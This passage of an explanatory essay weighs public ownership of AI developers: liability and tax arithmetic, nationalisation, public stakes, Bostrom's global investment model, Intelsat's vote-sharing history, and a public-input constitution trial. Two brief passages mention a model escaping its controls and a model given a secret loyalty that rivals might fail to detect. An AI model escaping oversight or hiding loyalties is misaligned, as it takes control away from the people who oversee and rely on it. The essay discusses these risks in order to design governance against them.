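The company expects a net gain of $5 billion from releasing the model, even though the expected harm is two and a half times what it earns. It would expect a gain at any probability of catastrophe below 1%, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. But the expected harm exceeds the company's earnings at any probability above 0.2%, so if the probability is between 0.2% and 1%, a company that cares only about money releases the model anyway.

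A $1 trillion limit is plausible. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion in June, so even together they could not have paid for this catastrophe.

The calculation leaves out what customers gain. If the model were worth $20 billion more to them than they paid, the total benefit would be $30 billion and the release would be worthwhile on average. But some of the people at risk might get none of that benefit, and nobody can measure a 0.5% chance of something that has never happened.

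The obvious remedy is to make the company legally liable for the harm. If weak laws meant the company would probably pay only $100 billion after a catastrophe, its expected loss would be $500 million. Full liability would raise the expected loss to $5 billion, but no higher, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

A government could tax the company in advance for the $4 trillion in harm that it could not pay for. The economist Anton Korinek distinguishes taxes that raise revenue from Pigouvian taxes, which discourage harm. With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the tax here would be 0.5% of that $4 trillion, or $20 billion. With full liability as well, the release would cost the company an expected $25 billion, so it would hold the model back. But if officials put the chance at 0.05% when it was really 0.5%, they would charge only $2 billion and the company would probably go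 ahead.

Compulsory insurance is another possibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that a mutual insurer, owned jointly by the AI companies, could make them share the cost of safety research. That would reduce free riding, because no company could leave its rivals to pay for the research. But such an insurer could not pay for a $5 trillion disaster either.

Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that governments may eventually have to nationalise the leading AI laboratories if the risks and legal liability become too great for companies. A Taiwanese opinion piece, *唯有AI國有化 才能承擔最後責任？* (聯合新聞網), takes the idea seriously but points out that Karp gave no economic mechanism to support it.

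Public ownership might help because a government that owned the company would have reason to consider all the harm to its own citizens, including harm that a private owner could never repay. But a regulator with the power to block a release could consider the same harm without owning the company. When the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay, the argument supports combining liability with a requirement for approval before release.

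### Did the public help to build it?

AI developers train their models on books, websites and computer code that billions of people wrote. In *Norway Should Buy OpenAI*, Jones (2026) adds that governments paid for early research on neural networks and that public universities trained many of the researchers. Jones calls the result "a commons being enclosed", a reference to private owners fencing off shared land. Jones wants Norway's $2 trillion state investment fund to buy OpenAI and then hand its management to an international institution. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also concludes that the public built AI and should own it.

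Contributing to something doesn't normally make a person its owner. Drug companies rely on publicly funded biology and novelists learn from library books, but this doesn't give the public ownership of the resulting drugs or novels. Anyone could have read the websites used to train an AI model, but turning them into a working model took billions of dollars' worth of chips and staff, which investors paid for and very few people could have afforded.

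Still, the scale and purpose of the copying are unusual. A novelist who learns from a library doesn't put every other novelist out of work. If AI replaces the people whose writing it learned from, they will have helped build their replacement without agreeing to it or being paid. That makes a good case for giving the public some of the income, but it doesn't explain why contributors should decide when to release a model, since having written some of the training data doesn't give someone special knowledge of AI safety.

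Baig and Annett propose something close to this, a dividend like the payments from a state investment fund. How much each person received would depend heavily on who counted as a contributor. If the companies paid $20 billion a year into such a fund, each of about 340 million Americans would get $59. But people all over the world wrote the training data, so a dividend paid only to Americans would pay them for other people's writing as well as their own. If all 8.2 billion people in the world shared the money, each would get about $2.40.

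### Is AI essential infrastructure?

Khanna describes Baig and Annett's concern that a few companies are building systems that whole economies may soon run on. The OECD's AI policy site has a similar argument that without public AI infrastructure, hospitals and schools will depend on monopolistic companies and on products designed for commercial purposes.

A railway that also owns a coal company can refuse to carry coal for rival producers, or charge them so much that they go out of business. Lockwood gives this example in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, quoting a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. An AI developer that sells both a model and software built on it could treat rival software makers in the same way.

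In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, but left the railways in private hands. Governments can likewise require the owner of essential infrastructure to serve everyone on equal terms, and can limit its prices.

Several companies sell frontier models, and open-weight models are only months behind, so AI is not yet a monopoly. A hospital that dislikes one supplier's terms can still switch, although rebuilding its software around another model may be expensive.

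Training a model costs a great deal, while serving each extra user costs comparatively little, which favours a few very large suppliers. If two companies each spend $10 billion to train nearly identical models, the second $10 billion looks like waste, as a second set of water pipes would. But the duplication is worth more in AI than in water supply, because the second company gives customers an alternative and has the skill to find faults in the first company's model.

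This argument comes closest to supporting public ownership. If one company controlled AI that everyone needed and nobody else could supply, and it could evade rules on price and access, the public might reasonably want to own it. The same would be true if one developer's lead gave it power over everyone else.

### Could regulation and tax do the job?

| If this argument is sound | The public should get | A government could provide it through |
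|---|---|---|
| People who bear the risk should have a say | A vote | Elected lawmakers who set limits on risk, and a regulator that enforces them |
| Companies do not pay for the harm they may cause | Liability | Lawsuits, compulsory insurance, charges on risky releases and approval in advance |
| The public's writing and taxes helped to build AI | A share of the income | Taxes on profits, data centres or the use of AI |
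| Nobody should have a private monopoly on essential infrastructure | Fair access, or ownership if rules fail | Competition law, limits on prices and a public alternative |

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders respond to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of the big AI companies. They share the senator's aims of democratic influence and shared wealth, but would pursue them separately. They would spread the income through taxes, and influence how companies behave through regulation and publicly run models. They also warn that a government with a large stake might protect the companies' profits instead of the public.

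In *Los gobiernos deben regular la IA, no ser sus dueños*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh compare regulating AI to regulating medicines. A drug regulator checks that pharmaceutical companies' drugs are safe and effective. It can do this without owning a laboratory, and nobody expects it to invent better drugs than the companies do.

This reply is largely right, but a tax and an ownership stake are not quite interchangeable. If a company pays out all its profit, a 20% profit tax and a 20% share of the company bring in the same amount. If it reports no profit because it spends everything on growth, the tax brings in nothing, while the shares may still rise in value. Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention a tax on data centres' energy use, which would avoid this problem. But it would do little to discourage companies from building dangerous models, because a small model that is good at hacking may use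 less electricity than a large, harmless one.

The reply also assumes that a government is willing to regulate. President Trump had rejected new AI rules by September 2026, so Americans could not count on federal regulation to give them a say. Ownership would not solve that problem by itself, since officials who refuse to regulate a company may be no more willing to restrain it as members of its board.

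Schneier and Nathan Sanders support nationalisation in at least one case. In August, they argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security) that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. The public would then be paying for the companies anyway, so it would have the same claim to own them as any other buyer.

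## What would shared ownership or control look like?

If the public bought OpenAI or Anthropic, somebody would still have to decide when a new model was safe to release. Who decided would depend on how the public organised its ownership. Some proposals would share control without changing the owners. The table compares six designs.

| Design | Who votes | Who is paid | Who can halt development | Who could capture it |
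|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Citizens, in ordinary elections | The treasury | The government | A president or ruling party |
| A public developer alongside private ones | Citizens, through the legislature that funds it | Users, through cheap access | The government, but only for its own models | The government of the day, or its suppliers |
| Public shareholdings or a wealth fund | The fund's managers, if its shares carry votes | Citizens, through dividends or public spending | The company, unless the fund has enough votes | Officials who want a high share price |
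| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | The company and its home government | Holders of supervoting shares, or the home government |
| An international project | Member governments | Member governments | Whoever has enough votes under the treaty | The largest member, or the company that builds the models |
| Citizens' assemblies and other public input | A sample of the public | Participants, who may receive a fee | The company, unless a law gives the assembly power | Whoever chooses the questions |

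### The dispute over nationalisation

A government that nationalised a developer would buy or seize its shares and appoint its managers. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, calls this "hard" nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts government stakes and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. Ackerman attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50. That reading is unfair, because victims of a smaller accident could still sue, but he has reason to object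 to a company proposing the limit for its own products. He also complains that outsiders can't see what the companies do.

Inspectors could get information about a company without owning it, but Baig and Annett have a better reason to prefer public ownership. As Khanna summarises it, economic concentration can turn into political power, and public ownership would weaken that connection. A company worth a trillion dollars can spend heavily on lobbying and elections to weaken its regulator, while a public agency has much less freedom to do so.

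Thierer thinks government control would concentrate power further. In a market, many companies try different ideas, and nobody has to know in advance which will work. Officials who co-owned the developers would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. Thierer fears this would harm free speech as well as innovation. He would instead deal with the dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

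The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports his view. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and then sue because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. If it had been nationalised, its managers would have worked for the people making the demand.

Khanna objects to nationalisation partly because of speed. He argues that bureaucracies reward caution and accountability, while breakthroughs come from rapid trial and error, so nationalised laboratories might build safer AI but would very likely build slower and less capable AI. He also asks what the state would own, since the case for owning frontier models is weaker when applied to chips and data centres. He wants the state to regulate AI companies instead of owning them. A state that owned an AI company would lose money by ruling against it. He also wants the state to set up controlled environments for testing new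 tools.

Supporters of nationalisation can accept that it would slow AI down. Amodei himself wants an extra year or two for safety research, so delay is a serious problem mainly if a less careful developer overtakes the state's project. Governments can also build quickly when they have to, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. But hardly any elected officials could oversee the Manhattan Project, even though the public owned it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

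### A public developer alongside private ones

Khanna's referee would need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies. A public developer could train others. It would build models with public money and offer them to schools, hospitals and researchers, while private companies continued to build theirs. The government would also learn what model training and safety testing cost, which would make it harder for a company to exaggerate the burden of a proposed rule.

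Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. In 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights and training data anyone can inspect. It was much less capable than the best commercial models. Keeping up with those would cost far more. On current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

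The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* objects that politics would raise the cost of a public model, for example if a future administration insisted on union labour or American-made equipment. The model's designers would also have to choose which newspapers it treats as reliable and which values it follows, and those choices could change with each president. This is a serious problem, but people who disliked the public model could use another, unless the government had nationalised all the good ones.

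A public developer would let a government see more of how AI is developed. It could pause its own work, but it would give the government no new power to stop other developers.

### Public shares without public control

Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Thierer reports that senior Trump administration officials have also held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about stakes or profit sharing. A stake brings in money, but it brings control only if it carries enough votes. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

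Anthropic's share classes would limit the government even more. If the company issued enough new Class A shares for the government to hold half of that class, the government would cast only about 25% of the general vote. The founders could still outvote everyone else through their Class F share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still choose most of the directors. To gain control, Congress would have to change the voting rules as well as take the shares.

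Norway would have the same difficulty with OpenAI. Even if it bought every ordinary share, it could not choose the directors unless the OpenAI Foundation gave up its Class N share. Jones chose Norway because it is a stable democracy that has managed its oil wealth well, but concedes that the purchase would require Norway to sell 40% of its fund's investments and break the fund's mandate, and that the US government would clearly block it. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the price would be over 60% of the fund.

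A stake would also give the government a reason to protect profits, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned. If Americans owned half of a company worth $1.25 trillion, a pause that cut its value by 10% would cost them $62.5 billion, or about $184 each. A president might hesitate to order such a pause shortly before an election.

isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026) rejects equity schemes, including one it attributes to Altman, because they would "make the public shareholders of their own disenfranchisement". The plan would give people control over data instead. One body would hold the data, another would run computations on it, and each use would need permission. Public universities would store much of the material. This could give contributors more bargaining power, but the plan covers only the data that goes into models, so a company that already had enough data could still release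 whatever it liked.

### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom would keep the developers private and let people and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, invest in them. The home government would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development until a company met them. It would also promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom is not strongly committed to this model, which he calls "basically the status quo", but he thinks its familiarity is an advantage. Courts already have experience protecting property, whereas a new world body for AI would be untested.

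He expects wide ownership to make the arrangement more stable. Politicians and wealthy people with shares in a developer would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure, and a rival country that stood to profit from an American company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Some of the data centres could be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

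Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a project equally and nobody else had any part of it, the coefficient would be:

1 − 0.042 = 0.958

Bostrom estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal, but the estimate is rough. A poor American would have a vote over a national project but none in a company whose shares she can't afford. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people without savings.

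The comparison also measures only money and leaves out votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries ten, and a third, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. If 1% of shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would hold 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

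The stock market listings of 2026 let the public buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, but the founders of both companies can still outvote public shareholders. A government's promise not to seize a company would not be enough to protect it from government pressure, since the Pentagon threatened much of Anthropic's business without trying to own the company.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be several developers or only one. Under the single-developer option, governments could subsidise the chosen developer, obstruct its competitors and let it buy them. Investors around the world might own it, but they would have no rival developer to compare it with.

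### How Intelsat divided the votes

An international project would go further by putting governments in charge of development. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in Intelsat, an organisation that owned a worldwide network of communications satellites.

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to set up a global satellite communications system with other countries. The United States wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union, and it wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

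Forethought finds that the United States chose to share the project without much foreign pressure. Pelton, who worked at Comsat in the 1960s, writes in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025) that American officials first considered separate deals with each country, until European governments formed a coalition and insisted on an international organisation. Both accounts can be true if the United States wanted partners and the Europeans made it set up a proper institution.

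Under the interim agreements of 1964, a country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, judged by its international telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. It could block any decision, but to pass an important one it needed the support of members holding another 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days without agreement, that requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay a launch but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

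The permanent *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) took effect in 1973. It based each member's investment on its share of the system's use, and its votes on the board on that investment. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Any excess was split equally among the others, so if the United States had been entitled to 46% on a board of 20, each of the other 19 members would have gained about 0.3 percentage points.

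Major decisions needed support from at least four board members holding two-thirds of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block most proposals, because everyone else had only 60%. But the board could also act if all but three of its members agreed, however many votes those three held. Each country had one vote in a separate assembly, but on policy the assembly could mostly only make recommendations.

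The American share fell further as other countries joined and used the satellites more. Shifflet (1985), in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat*, counts 19 members in 1964 and 109 in 1983. By 1996 Intelsat had 139 members and Comsat's investment share was down to 19%, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors. The share also rose by about two points in a single year, according to Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%*.

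Historians disagree about whether the United States expected to lose control. Shifflet argues that the United States meant Comsat to manage the system indefinitely and expected to keep its monopoly on the technology. Forethought thinks American negotiators knew their lead would shrink and gave up later influence to get what they wanted in early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that could serve poor countries cheaply. Either way, the treaty took votes away from the strongest member without anyone having to force it out.

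### Why its members privatised it

Intelsat worked well for years. It reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But by the 1980s private companies could afford their own satellites, and undersea fibre-optic cables were taking over telephone calls. President Reagan decided in 1984 that the United States needed more competition, and the company PanAmSat began launching rival satellites in 1988.

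The newcomers complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and that nobody could sue it. Many of its owners were state telephone companies that also decided which satellite operators could enter their countries. GAO cites an analysis that found Intelsat's owners generally added large markups when reselling its services. The members had protected Intelsat because it was a risky public project, but some were now using that protection to overcharge their own citizens.

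Some of Intelsat's owners wanted change for a different reason. Hecker (2005), in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, told Congress that these owners found decisions among so many governments too slow for a competitive market. Many developing countries resisted, fearing that private companies would not serve them at reasonable prices. In 2000 Congress made Intelsat's access to the American market depend on privatisation, and in July 2001 Intelsat transferred its business to a private company. The former members received shares in proportion to their investments. Four private investors bought the company in 2005, and a small intergovernmental body remained to monitor its public service obligations.

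### Where the likeness to AI breaks down

An AI project might have to decide within days whether to stop a model that was escaping its controls, whereas Intelsat's members could argue for months about a satellite without putting anyone in danger. Military uses would also be harder to separate from civilian ones. Armed forces built their own satellite systems for secret messages, but the same AI model can write software for a bank or plan an attack.

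The United States' partners also have more bargaining power than they did in 1964. The United States hardly needed their technology then, but it now relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Forethought thinks this makes a joint project more attractive to the United States, though allies may also hold out longer for better terms.

Tying votes to use makes less sense for AI than it did for telephone networks. The heaviest telephone users had good reason to want a reliable network, and people who made no calls lost little by having no vote. The heaviest AI users might want the fastest releases, while a country that used little AI could still suffer from a catastrophe caused by it.

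CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, although richer members pay more. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public. That works for physics, but an AI laboratory that published its most capable models would give criminals and hostile governments access to them. A large contributor might also refuse to let much smaller ones outvote it on a technology that affects its security.

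### One project or several?

In 2026 Forethought sketched an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others could invest, and countries that stopped training frontier models would receive some equity. The project would hire existing companies to build the models, and its members would ban all other frontier training in their territory.

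The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so they could pass only with support from both the United States and other founders. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, to stop the United States from seizing the project. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

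These technical locks matter more than the voting rules, because half the data centres would be in the United States and a government that had decided to break the treaty would not wait for a vote. But the locks would have to work against the country with the most access to the hardware, and the proposal does not show that they could.

A merged project would also remove the checks that rivals provide. Hugging Face can expose a failure at OpenAI, and evaluators can compare one company's model with another's. A researcher who resigns in protest can work for a competitor. If one project had a monopoly and somebody took control of it or gave its models a secret loyalty, there may be nobody else with AI good enough to find out.

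The proposal accepts that centralisation could lead to abuse of power, but argues that a project without close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments, when a pause of even a few months might be very valuable. Several democracies would also watch one another, since each would fear losing its power to the rest. That is an advantage over a project run by one country. But Intelsat's owners often protected it from competitors when they should have regulated it fairly, and governments with a stake in the only AI developer would have an even stronger reason to protect it.

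### What happened when the public wrote the rules

Companies can also consult the public without changing their ownership. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

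Polis identified two groups of people who tended to vote alike. To find rules that both could accept, the researchers multiplied the two groups' levels of agreement with each statement. A statement with 80% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 56%. One with 95% and 20% would score only 19%, even if a majority of all participants liked it.

The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

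Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models performed about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. The trial showed that ordinary people could change a model's behaviour without making it less useful.

The participants had no power beyond that. Anthropic helped choose the method and decided how to turn the statements into training material, and it had not promised to sell the resulting model. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test similar methods, and in 2025 it compared its rules for models with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. It changed some of the rules but decided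 itself which suggestions to accept.

In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion over five weekends and recommended changing it. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI would also need to be tied to a binding decision, such as a law requiring a regulator to adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why not. Members meeting for a few weekends could reasonably decide how much risk the public should accept, but they would be less suited to judging whether a particular model exceeds that limit, which takes expert testers with access to the model.
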